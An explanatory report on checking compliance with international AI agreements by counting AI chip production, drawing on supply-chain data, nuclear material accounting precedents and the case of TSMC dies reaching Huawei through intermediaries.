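# Monitoring AI Chip Production Instead of Inspecting Data Centres

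## How AI chips are made and what counting them can show

Monitoring AI chip production is a proposed way to check whether states comply with an international agreement to limit AI development. An AI chip here means a data-centre processor built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. Training the largest models takes many thousands of these chips, so an agreement can limit how many chips a state may own or how much computation a developer may use for one training run. No such agreement is in force, though researchers have drafted several.

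The most direct check would be to send inspectors into the data centres. They would need facility access, meaning permission to enter from the state where the chips are installed and run (the host state), and a government that treats AI as a matter of national security may well refuse. Under production accounting, a checking party instead estimates how many chips the host state holds from records of what companies made, sold, moved and retired. Many of those records are kept outside the host state. A supplier state has jurisdiction over a step of chip production that few other states can perform. If there were many supplier states, counting would be no easier than inspecting, so the case for counting depends on who performs each step of production.

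### From design to data centre

The four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, are all American and pay other companies to manufacture their chips. Google and Amazon also pay other companies for part of the design work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes data on computing power, lists Broadcom as Google's long-standing partner and Marvell and Alchip as Amazon's. China's main designers are Huawei and Cambricon. Designers know how many chips they ordered and who bought them, and the United States has jurisdiction over these records for the four largest. The designs themselves are files, so counting them would be pointless.

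A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, then prints the circuits on discs of silicon called wafers. This process, lithography, uses deep ultraviolet light (DUV) for the coarser layers and extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) for the finest. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, which gives the Dutch government a say in who can equip a leading-edge factory. Each finished wafer yields dozens of logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating.

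Nearly all the logic dies in today's leading AI chips come from TSMC, in Taiwan. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced fabrication at about 90%, which is the relevant figure for an agreement on AI. Lower figures for TSMC measure its share of revenue from chips of every kind, including phone processors and display drivers. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 5.9% and China's SMIC at 5.4%. Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* puts TSMC at 73% for the same quarter, and Lahiri (2026), in *What Is Going on With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?*, reports Counterpoint's third-quarter figure as 75%. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market research firm IDC, expected only 44% for 2026, using IDC's broader market definition, which includes companies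 that make their own non-memory chips.

A chip plant is subject to the laws of the country where it stands as well as those of its owner's home country. Taiwan's government can regulate TSMC, but TSMC's factory in Arizona already makes Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100's, as Lahiri notes, so part of the fabrication step now falls under American law. South Korea regulates Samsung's foundry, and China regulates SMIC, so in any agreement covering China, SMIC's output counts as the host state's own production.

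A separate group of companies makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the logic die and without which an AI chip runs slowly. Three firms supply nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix at 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33% and Micron at 18% (the figures are rounded). A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. Market shares can shift a good deal in a year, but there are still three main suppliers, and the governments concerned are still those of South Korea and the United States. China's CXMT does not appear in the HBM figures, but it makes DRAM, the type of memory stacked in HBM. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) reports that CXMT's share of the whole DRAM market rose from 4% to 10% over the same year, then slipped to 9% in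 the third quarter.

Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and the HBM into one chip. TSMC calls its version CoWoS, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes CoWoS capacity as essentially under TSMC's control, so Taiwan is involved at a second step in the supply chain. Using industry benchmarks, Epoch estimates that capacity grew from 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to between 65,000 and 75,000 at the end of 2025. In March 2026, Zeng gave a monthly figure of 125,000.

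After packaging, assemblers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron of Taiwan, or Dell and Supermicro of the United States, mount the chips in servers and ship them to cloud companies and other buyers. Many firms in many countries can do this work, so no government controls it. Fabrication, HBM production, packaging and EUV lithography, by contrast, are chokepoints, steps that only one or a few companies can perform.

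Some chokepoints would tell a monitor more about AI chip production than others. Epoch estimates that the four large American designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply by value in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. Most of the remaining logic production goes into other products, such as phones. Almost every HBM stack or CoWoS wafer ends up in an AI chip, but a monitor counting wafers at TSMC would learn little about AI without knowing which design each wafer carried. Foundries make the logic dies roughly 16 weeks before a chip ships, and packaging takes place roughly 8 weeks before, once the HBM has arrived. A monitor with access to factory records could therefore see a delivery coming about four months ahead.

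Records from several steps can also be checked against one another. Someone secretly making 50,000 AI chips would need undeclared dies, HBM and packaging slots from different companies under different governments. Epoch already does a version of this check using only public information. It estimates how many chips each designer made, uses die sizes, yields and memory per chip to convert those counts into wafers, packaging and memory, and subtracts the result from total supply. Epoch labels the remainder "Other" and treats it with caution, since it can include untracked designers, idle capacity, stockpiles or modelling error.

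Unless a monitor knows which chip a buyer is making, it can only convert parts into a range of possible chip counts, and better records would only partly fix this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* lists Nvidia's B300 chip with 288 gigabytes of HBM and the older H200 with only 141. If memory makers shipped 288 million gigabytes to one buyer, that would be enough for one million B300s or just over two million H200s.

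### Why nobody can hear a training run

In arms control, outsiders can detect underground nuclear tests without records or permission from the testing state. The explosion sends seismic waves through the Earth, and stations in other countries record them. Analysts work out the location from the arrival times, and they can usually tell an explosion from an earthquake by its depth and the mix of wave types. North Korea has never signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, yet foreign stations recorded all six of the tests that it announced between 2006 and 2017. However, a small explosion in a large cavity may escape notice, and seismic waves alone do not prove that a blast was nuclear.

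A training run produces no comparable signal. Its calculations are spread over weeks or months, during which the data centre gives off heat and draws electricity steadily. A data centre answering customers' questions does the same, so even a perfect measurement from outside would show that a large computing facility exists but not what it computes.

Small data centres are hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares detection methods by size of site. Satellites reliably pick out data centres above about 10 megawatts, the load of roughly 10,000 H100s, because the cooling plant looks out of place on a building of that size. At a tenth of that scale, the chillers resemble those of a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open-source analysis, and Koopmanschap and Barten allow that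 intelligence agencies may do better. They also note that a state could make a facility harder to detect by trying to conceal it, and they do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Electricity records could narrow the search, but the host state's utilities keep them.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, similarly recommend tracking chips in preference to looking for secret data centres. They reason that the chip supply chain is narrow, and that developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so someone could cheat without building anything conspicuous. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that a system built on this narrow supply chain would need the agreement of fewer players.

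Production accounting requires fewer parties to agree, but it still depends on cooperation, from the supplier states instead of the host state. Taiwan would have to make TSMC open its production records to a foreign party, or collect them itself and vouch for the totals. South Korea would have to do the same with its memory makers, and the Netherlands with ASML's sales and servicing. These companies guard customer orders and yields as trade secrets, and any of the governments could withdraw later. A seismic network does not depend on goodwill in this way, at least not on that of the state it monitors.

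The United States is a further complication because it is both a supplier state and a very large host state. It can estimate how many chips China holds from its own companies' records and rely on its allies for the rest. China would have more difficulty counting American chips, because the United States itself holds much of the evidence. It would depend on Taiwan and South Korea for figures that the United States could not alter. Koopmanschap and Barten explicitly set this problem of mutual checking aside. Counting works best for a host state that imports its chips and makes none of the parts.

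### The accounting identity

Counting different chips together requires a common unit, since an older chip may do a small fraction of a newer one's work. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* computes it by dividing a chip's theoretical peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. H100e is a rough proxy for what a stock of chips can do because it ignores memory. An H200 has the same peak as an H100 and counts as one H100e, although its larger memory makes it considerably faster at some tasks.

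With the unit settled, the stock that a state holds at any date follows from simple bookkeeping:

chips held = opening stock + recorded deliveries + domestic production + diverted arrivals − exports − retirements

Supplier states can measure recorded deliveries well. Designers, foundries and packagers know what they shipped, and a government with the legal power to ask for their shipping records could count chips much more accurately than outside analysts, who infer unit numbers from revenue. Even without that power, Epoch produces estimates that mostly have a 90% range of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

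The opening stock is the number of chips in the country when monitoring begins, including the legacy stockpile of chips or parts that the state acquired earlier. Supplier states can reconstruct part of this stock from old sales, but the estimates become less reliable the further back they go, and sales records do not show what buyers later resold or scrapped. Epoch's series starts in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers.

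Foreign suppliers cannot see how many chips a state's domestic industry makes, but they can count some of the inputs: lithography machines sold, HBM shipped, and logic dies made abroad for a domestic designer. From these counts they can estimate the maximum number of chips the industry could have made, provided it has no other source of the scarcest part.

Diverted arrivals are chips that reached the state from a recorded buyer elsewhere, without being recorded and often illegally. No supplier state can measure them directly, because diversion is by definition unrecorded. Koopmanschap and Barten use an indirect method. They subtract the chips with a known owner from all the chips made, and treat the remainder as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster anywhere. Their figures leave on the order of a million unaccounted chips, meaning chips known to exist whose owner or location nobody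 can establish. The ceiling applies to the whole world and doesn't show which state has the chips. Diversion also makes the count too low for the state that receives the chips and too high for the recorded buyer's country, which appears to hold chips that have left.

The remaining quantities are the two outflows, exports and retirements. The host state's customs service records exports, and importing countries could choose to share their own records of the same trade. Retirements happen inside the host state's data centres, where outsiders can't see them. Epoch makes no explicit allowance for retirements, reasoning that sales have grown so quickly that old chips make up little of the total.

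An invented example shows how the terms interact. A state enters an agreement on 1 January with 420,000 H100e, but the supplier states estimate its opening stock at 300,000. The error is within Epoch's typical margin, which would put the range at 200,000 to 450,000. The example assumes, in the supplier states' favour, that every other entry in the year's accounts is exactly right.

| H100e | Supplier states' books | True figure |
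|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 300,000 | 420,000 |
| Recorded deliveries | +100,000 | +100,000 |
| Domestic production | +20,000 | +20,000 |
| Diverted arrivals | 0 | 0 |
| Exports | −10,000 | −10,000 |
| Retirements | −30,000 | −30,000 |
| Held on 31 December | 380,000 | 500,000 |

The books omit 120,000 H100e, more than the year's deliveries. A 5% error in the delivery records would have changed the total by only 5,000. Perfecting those records would not reduce the larger gap, which persists until the old chips wear out. If the second year repeats the first, the state will hold 580,000 and the books will show 460,000.

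Epoch observes that, under the rapid growth of recent years, the last two years of sales make up most of the world's computing stock. If that growth continued, an error in the count of older chips would soon matter less. But an agreement to limit AI might well slow or freeze chip purchases, and the opening stock would then remain a large part of the total for years. Correcting the error would take a verified declaration at the start, with people visiting facilities to count the chips, which is the kind of access that production accounting was supposed to make unnecessary.

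### How many, where, and for what

Even if the records were perfect, the checking party would know how many chips a state has but not where they are or what they compute. The chip trade makes location and use separate problems.

A delivery record gives the buyer and perhaps an address. Epoch counts chips as delivered before they are installed, so some may still be in a warehouse, and the owner may later move or resell them. Scher and Thiergart consider two ways to track them. With the host state's consent, inspectors can visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Servers in known places can also send signals to a chip and verify roughly where it is from how quickly it replies. This requires that no one has extracted the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, so the chip must be able to withstand tampering by a government.

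Counting chips at the factory gives even less information about how they are used. Epoch AI notes that most developers of the most advanced models rent the chips they train on. A company can also rent chips in another country, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board names as a way around any check that relies on location or on tracing shipments. A state with a small and accurately counted stock could thus run a large training job abroad. To learn what a set of chips is doing, Scher and Thiergart propose checks inside data centres, which would keep a register of their workloads and let a verifier re-run some of them to show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

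The number of chips does limit the size of a training run, which is measured by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. An H100 performs at most about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. In 90 days, the 120,000 H100e missing from the invented state's books could perform about 1.9 × 10^27 operations at full speed, or about 6 × 10^26 at a third of it. Four of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. The missing chips could exceed all four limits at full speed, and the two lowest at the slower, more realistic rate.

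## The nuclear precedent of counting plutonium and enriched uranium

A nuclear weapon needs at least a few kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are difficult to make. Plutonium forms when uranium fuel sits in a reactor, and a chemical plant must then separate it from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, and an enrichment plant must raise that share to at least 20% before the uranium is practical for a weapon. Few plants can do either job, so nuclear accounting is the closest existing test of production accounting for chips.

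Almost all counting of plutonium and enriched uranium has taken place inside the plants, with the owner's permission. Outsiders have relied on production estimates alone where a state kept them out, most famously in the case of the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Analysts hoped these estimates would support a treaty ending production for weapons, but the superpowers never concluded one.

### Material accounting under safeguards

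The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. These checks, known as safeguards, use a bookkeeping method much like the stock equation for chips. The method uses a single plant's records to calculate the book inventory, the amount of material that should be there. The operator also measures the material actually there. The gap between the two figures is the inventory difference, which accountants used to call "material unaccounted for".

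Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. Its book inventory is 520 kg. If measurements find only 512 kg, the inventory difference is 8 kg. The IAEA regards the diversion of 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium as significant, according to *Stopping the Production of Fissile Materials for Weapons* (Albright, Levi and von Hippel, 1985). The agency calls this amount a significant quantity, roughly enough for one weapon.

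The missing 8 kg may have been stolen or may be stuck in the pipework, or the instruments may have misread. Inspectors can't tell which from the accounts alone, so they have to go and look. Like bank inspectors, to use Albright and colleagues' comparison, they check reported stocks against actual ones. They also measure the radiation from randomly chosen fuel assemblies to make sure nobody has substituted dummies, put tamper-proof seals on stores, and install cameras where seals are impractical. Albright and colleagues expected these methods to catch a diversion of less than 1% of the material flowing through a country's reactor fuel system.

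Safeguards depend on access to the state under suspicion. States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons accept this access in advance and must declare all their nuclear material to the IAEA.

### The American plutonium account

The United States has published a full account of its own plutonium, which shows how large the errors can be even when the accountant has every record and can enter every building. The account, the Department of Energy's *Plutonium* (1996), covers 1944 to September 1994. It is more detailed than anything other nuclear-armed states had released by 2010, according to the *Global Fissile Material Report 2010* by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of arms-control experts.

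| US government plutonium, 1944 to September 1994 | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Produced or otherwise acquired | 111.4 |
| Used in war and nuclear tests | −3.4 |
| Discarded as waste | −3.4 |
| Inventory difference | −2.8 |
| Consumed in reactors or turned into other materials | −1.2 |
| Sent to foreign countries | −0.7 |
| Radioactive decay and other losses | −0.4 |
| Transferred to US industry | −0.1 |
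| Stock in September 1994 | 99.5 |

The entries add up to 99.4 tonnes, and the Department of Energy attributes the 0.1-tonne discrepancy to rounding and to transactions that remain secret. The inventory difference is about 2.5% of all the plutonium acquired, or 350 significant quantities in the IAEA's units.

In its chapter on *Plutonium Removals*, the department blames most of the gap on measurement problems. Plutonium clings to the inside of equipment, where instruments measure it poorly, and some went unmeasured in spills or waste. About 68% of the gap arose before the late 1960s, when calculations of how much plutonium a reactor had made were less accurate. The contractors that handled the most material also had the largest gaps, as one would expect from measurement error. A later update, reported by Inside Defense, lowered the total gap to 2.4 tonnes.

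This explanation is plausible, but the department was judging its own sites, and an error of this size could hide a theft. The International Panel on Fissile Materials noted that in 2010 the US government was still debating whether up to 300 kg of weapon-grade uranium, or 12 significant quantities, had gone from an American naval fuel plant to Israel in the late 1960s. Investigators had full access to the plant's records but had not settled the question in more than forty years.

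Other states may have worse records. Britain's auditors found that a considerable number of documents from its programme's early years had been destroyed. Some of the surviving papers did not give the level of enrichment, and for others the auditors had to work out the units.

### Estimating Soviet plutonium from the air

The Soviet government published no production figures, but analysts could measure krypton-85, a radioactive gas released during reprocessing. Fission in a reactor produces the gas, and most of it stays inside the fuel until a plant cuts up and dissolves the fuel to extract the plutonium. Krypton-85 hardly reacts with anything and has a half-life of about 11 years, so it builds up in the atmosphere and spreads around the globe.

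von Hippel, Albright and Levi (1986), in *Quantities of Fissile Materials in US and Soviet Nuclear Weapons Arsenals*, worked backwards from the concentration of this gas in the air. Researchers on Atlantic voyages had measured it at different latitudes. From these readings the three estimated how much krypton-85 the whole atmosphere contained, then added back what had already decayed. They subtracted the releases they could attribute to nuclear tests, Western reprocessing plants and leaking fuel. That left about 60 million curies (a unit of radioactivity) for the Soviet Union up to the end of 1983, give or take 10 million. Each tonne of weapon-grade plutonium corresponds to about 0.43 million curies, so the total came to 140 tonnes, with a margin of 25 either way.

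The margin of about 18% is narrower than the factor of 1.5 that Epoch AI attaches to its chip estimates, but it does not cover a bias in the method. Some of the krypton came from reprocessing fuel from submarines, research reactors and power stations, so von Hippel and colleagues called the 140 tonnes an overestimate. To gauge the bias, they applied the same method to the United States and got 110 tonnes, whereas a calculation using other American data gave about 90, with a margin of 7. The US government later declared 85.0 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium in its 1994 stock, close to the second figure. Scaling the Soviet figure down by the same proportion would give about 115 tonnes, but the two countries may not have reprocessed a similar mix of fuel.

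The subtraction also depended on other countries' honesty and record-keeping. France's La Hague plant reported releasing about 50% more krypton in some years than its fuel should have produced. The researchers repeatedly asked the French government why but received no explanation. They judged that the discrepancy added less than one million curies of uncertainty, which was tolerable in this case.

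Nobody can say exactly how accurate the estimate was, because Russia has never declared its military plutonium production. Diakov (2011), in *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia*, used historical documents and memoirs about the reactors to improve on earlier estimates. The Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies in Moscow puts Cold War output at about 126 tonnes. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Consolidating fissile materials in Russia's nuclear complex* (2009) gives a total of 145 tonnes, with 55 in warheads and 90 in the custody of Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition* (2024) gives a total of 128 tonnes, including 15 tonnes separated since 1997. All three figures fall within the 1986 range of 115 to 165 tonnes, but this is weaker evidence than it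 seems, because some count what Russia made and others what it still holds, and all cover years after 1983.

There was no estimate for enriched uranium, because enrichment releases no equivalent of krypton-85. Even after the Soviet archives had partly opened, the estimate of Soviet output in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (Podvig, 2011), about 1,250 tonnes, still had a margin of 120 tonnes. That margin alone equals 4,800 significant quantities of 25 kg each.

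Krypton-85 has also become harder to use. Schoeppner, Glaser and Walker (2015) warn in *Detecting clandestine plutonium separation activities with krypton-85* that gas already in the air from known plants may mask a secret one. *Present and future potential of krypton-85* models releases from hidden plants against this background and finds that, at a feasible cost, monitoring has a chance of detecting only plants that separate at least one significant quantity of plutonium a week, which is over 400 kg a year.

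### Checking South Africa's declaration

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and declared its nuclear material to the IAEA later that year. The agency's inspectors then had to establish whether the state, which had run a secretive enrichment programme for more than a decade, had left anything off the list. Chip monitoring has the same problem with its opening stock, the chips that exist before monitoring begins, because a list can be accurate and still omit items.

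The highly enriched uranium had come from a pilot enrichment plant near Pretoria. Inspectors used its operating records to calculate how much the plant could have produced, then compared this with the declared stock and the leftover depleted uranium. At first the uranium-235 did not balance, so they spent many more months on the records, took measurements and interviewed people who had run the plant.

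In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built six nuclear devices and dismantled them before IAEA inspections began. The government invited the inspectors to visit any site, including former weapons buildings and the shafts it had drilled in the Kalahari Desert for a possible test. The IAEA concluded that the amount of enriched uranium South Africa's plant could have made was consistent with the declaration, but it did not claim to have proved that nothing was missing.

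Production figures were central to the check, but they came from South Africa's own logbooks, and the inspectors needed its staff and sites to interpret them. South Africa also wanted the inspectors to succeed. A government trying to hide a few bombs' worth of uranium could have withheld the logbooks or the staff.

Detailed operating records are still valuable because they are hard to fake. North Korea reportedly gave the United States 18,000 pages of them on its plutonium production in 2008, and the International Panel on Fissile Materials considers it very difficult to alter so many pages consistently. The panel also describes a physical check, one of the methods called nuclear archaeology. Neutrons change trace elements in a reactor's graphite, so inspectors can estimate from a sample how much plutonium the reactor made over its lifetime. This too requires entry to the site, and it must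 happen before the owner dismantles the reactor. The panel notes that even a 1% error in reconstructing American or Russian stocks would equal enough material for hundreds of warheads.

### Iraq and the Khan network

Supplier states have long tried to keep weapon technology out of certain countries by controlling exports of specialised equipment. Iraq partly avoided these controls by making equipment at home. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared sites, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered a large undeclared enrichment programme. Much of it used electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. Export controls focused on newer methods, and Iraq could make many of the parts itself. It also covertly bought foreign equipment for a second method, gas centrifuges.

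Inspections failed in Iraq because they covered only declared sites. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite them (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*), which pushed governments to strengthen the system. Counting exports would not have been enough either, because Iraq was willing to use an old, wasteful process that depended less on foreign suppliers. A state cut off from the best chip factories could likewise make worse chips at home.

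Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a contractor to the European enrichment industry and took centrifuge designs home with him. Pakistan then bought parts abroad, often from companies that sold them as ordinary industrial goods. Khan and his associates later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a private network of middlemen and workshops in several countries. Parts for Libya were made in Malaysia and went through Dubai. By ordering from places with weak export controls, the network avoided the states that thought they controlled the supply. Western intelligence agencies uncovered much of the network, and in 2003 they intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya.

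Chips are partly protected against this kind of network. Unlike centrifuge parts, advanced logic dies can't be made in a workshop, so a smuggler of AI chips has to start with ones that a known factory produced. Total production would still be on record, even if the records showed the wrong buyer. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists local manufacture and the use of older chips as ways around tracking through customs data, neither of which leaves anything at the border for customs officers to notice.

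After Iraq, the IAEA gained more ways to find nuclear material left out of the accounts. Agreements called Additional Protocols make it easier for inspectors to visit undeclared sites, and national intelligence agencies can volunteer tips about where to look. According to Baker, the strongest widely used version of safeguards has had no known major failure, although few states are known to have seriously tested it.

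### How far chips resemble plutonium

Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they are separate objects with serial numbers. They do not stick to pipes or evaporate, so most of the causes of the American inventory difference do not apply. A factory can record that it shipped 10,000 chips without using an instrument to estimate the number. But a serial number helps to find a missing chip only if someone can read it, and the chip may be inside a server in the host state.

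Plutonium production, like AI chip production, is also concentrated. Fourteen reactors at two sites made 103.4 of the 111.4 tonnes in the American account, according to the Department of Energy's *Plutonium Acquisitions*. After production, though, plutonium moved mostly between government sites, whereas companies buy and resell AI chips by the million. Everyone who handles separated plutonium also has reason to ask where it has been, because they know it can be used to make a bomb, while a data-centre operator buying a used server has no comparable reason to ask.

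Plutonium-239, the main isotope in weapon-grade plutonium, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so any missing from the accounts in 1950 is still usable. Chips lose much of their value within years as faster ones appear. In this respect they are more like tritium, a form of hydrogen that makes warheads more efficient and has a half-life of 12 years. Albright and colleagues point out that a state must keep making tritium to maintain even a frozen arsenal. A hidden stock of chips would similarly become less useful over time, as long as the agreement still let factories make faster ones.

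It is also unclear what amount should count as significant. For a ban on new production by the superpowers, Albright and colleagues considered it enough to detect violations that would add more than 1% a year to a stockpile, or about a tonne of plutonium, which is over 100 times the IAEA's threshold. They reasoned that a few more bombs would matter far less to a state with thousands than a first bomb would to a state with none.

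An agreement on AI would face the same choice. A small percentage error in the count may be tolerable if the purpose is to keep two rivals roughly level. If the purpose is to prevent any training run above a limit, the error has to be compared with the number of chips that run would need. At a third of peak speed for 90 days, a run of 10^24 FLOP would need about 200 H100s, and one of 10^27 about 190,000. For a state with a million H100e, an error of 2.5%, the size of the American plutonium gap, would be 25,000 H100e, which is more than enough for the smaller run and far too few for the larger. Whether counting is accurate enough therefore depends heavily on the limit negotiators choose.

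Baker is more optimistic about AI treaties than these differences might suggest, but assumes a system with inspections. In that system, mechanisms built into specialised chips would enforce rules on training with large numbers of them, and inspectors would check the mechanisms. Baker argues that preparation could reduce the likely problems of secrecy, cost and lack of precedent to levels that states managed in nuclear arms control. Nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their civilian nuclear facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. Baker's rough calculations put the direct cost of inspections at or below that of nuclear safeguards, provided that ordinary consumer chips do not offer a way around the rules. The chip mechanisms still needed research, and Baker thought that states would probably accept less expense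 and intrusion in checks on AI than in checks on nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a lower priority.

The main reason for relying on production accounting is the expectation that states will refuse to let inspectors in. If Baker is right, that expectation may be too pessimistic. The same history also supports starting with something weaker, because the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones. Safeguards began with research reactors before they covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Counting chips at the factory could serve as the weaker system while states negotiate access.

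Building a bomb took years, which left time to discover secret programmes that the early nuclear monitoring systems had missed. Baker reports that every such programme either came to light or ended before it produced a weapon. A hidden cluster of chips could finish a forbidden training run in a few months, leaving much less time to correct a mistake in the count.

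## The chip dies TSMC made for Huawei, and the factory rule that followed

A company that wants advanced logic dies secretly has to order them from a foundry under someone else's name. Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, obtained between two and three million dies from TSMC this way while American law barred TSMC from supplying it. TSMC knew how many dies it had made, but its records listed another company as the customer.

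### The orders and the discovery

Huawei sells its AI chips under the name Ascend. The Ascend 910B contains one logic die, and the newer 910C joins two of the same dies in one package. Huawei is on the US government's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that nobody may supply with controlled goods without a US licence. In 2020 the government tightened the terms of Huawei's listing, which cut off its access to TSMC for Ascend chips and phone processors, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Huawei could still use SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry, but only about one in five of the Ascend dies SMIC made worked fully.

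Huawei therefore went back to TSMC through intermediaries, which CSIS describes as shell companies. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, names one company, the Chinese chip designer Sophgo, and says that Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through it. Sophgo has denied any business relationship with Huawei. According to CSIS, an unnamed Taiwanese official told the *New York Times* that Huawei had ended up with the chips.

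The scheme came to light in October 2024, when TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC die inside an Ascend 910B. Each foundry's process produces transistors and wiring of characteristic dimensions, so analysts can identify a die's maker under a microscope. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* credits the discovery to TechInsights and TSMC together, and reports that TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei's proxies and began an internal investigation. By April 2025 the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained 910Bs and 910Cs, and Patel and colleagues write that all of them contained TSMC dies.

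The US government responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, also added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to the Entity List that month, 14 under China and two under Singapore.

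In April 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that the US government was fining TSMC $1 billion, about twice the value of the Sophgo orders. That spring, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, described the fine as still under assessment. Neither reported that TSMC had paid.

### How many dies, and how many chips

Outsiders have produced three estimates, which do not all count the same thing.

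| Source | Dies TSMC made | Ascend chips they could yield |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | More than 2 million for Huawei | 1 million 910Cs, before packaging losses |
| Patel and colleagues | 2.9 million for Huawei | 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs |
| IFP | More than 3 million for Chinese AI efforts, over 2 million of them for Huawei | About 1 million 910Cs |

The CSIS figure came from government officials, who also said that Huawei had all the dies. It is a minimum, so it is consistent with the 2.9 million. IFP's larger total includes dies that TSMC made for other Chinese companies, some of them legally.

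Packaging losses reduce the number of finished chips. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of 910Cs survived the step that joins the two dies to their memory, which would reduce 1 million possible chips to 750,000. Patel and colleagues' figures use all 2.9 million dies, so they don't allow for these losses. Each chip also needs HBM, which Huawei had to stockpile separately.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that a 910C equals about 0.77 H100e and a 910B about 0.34. At those rates, the dies were equivalent to between 580,000 H100e (the CSIS minimum, after packaging losses) and 1.1 million H100e (Patel and colleagues' figure, before packaging losses). Even the lower figure would be enough for three simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^27 FLOP each, at a third of peak speed.

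These are peak ratings, and Ascend chips fall short of them in practice. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reportedly found the 910C unattractive for training and rated it at about 60% of an H100's performance for running finished models.

Making 2.9 million working dies itself would have taken SMIC about nine months of its entire 7-nanometre output, which CSIS reports was 20,000 wafers a month in late 2024. CSIS estimates that a wafer holds roughly 80 Ascend dies, of which about 16 came out fully working at SMIC, so SMIC would have needed about 181,000 wafers. Even the minimum of 2 million dies would have taken six months, and SMIC also had to make phone chips.

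Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. They estimate that both numbers would have been much lower without the stock of TSMC dies, which they call a "die bank". In September 2025 they expected the stock to run out within nine months.

### What TSMC's records would have told a monitor

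TSMC makes chips by the wafer, so it could hardly have lost count. At 80 dies per wafer, 2.9 million dies would fill at least 36,000 wafers, and no published account suggests that any went missing. Outsiders disagree about whether TSMC made two million dies or nearly three million, but the company could presumably settle the question quickly from its records.

For export control, the whole problem was that the customer's name was wrong, since Huawei was barred and Sophgo at the time was not. The error would have mattered less under a treaty that caps national totals, because monitors would only need to count China's chips, not identify which Chinese company held them. Sophgo is also Chinese, and TSMC's dies went to China, so delivery records would probably have put them in the right country.

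A monitor does need to know that the chip is an AI chip, and the records would have helped less with this. Most advanced logic production goes into phones and other products, so someone ordering an AI die under a false name can plausibly say it is for one of those products. The Bureau of Industry and Security observes that customers may misrepresent a chip's performance, that a foundry's contract may forbid it to analyse the customer's design file, and that performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. A monitor who counted only the dies that customers declared as AI chips could have missed all of Huawei's.

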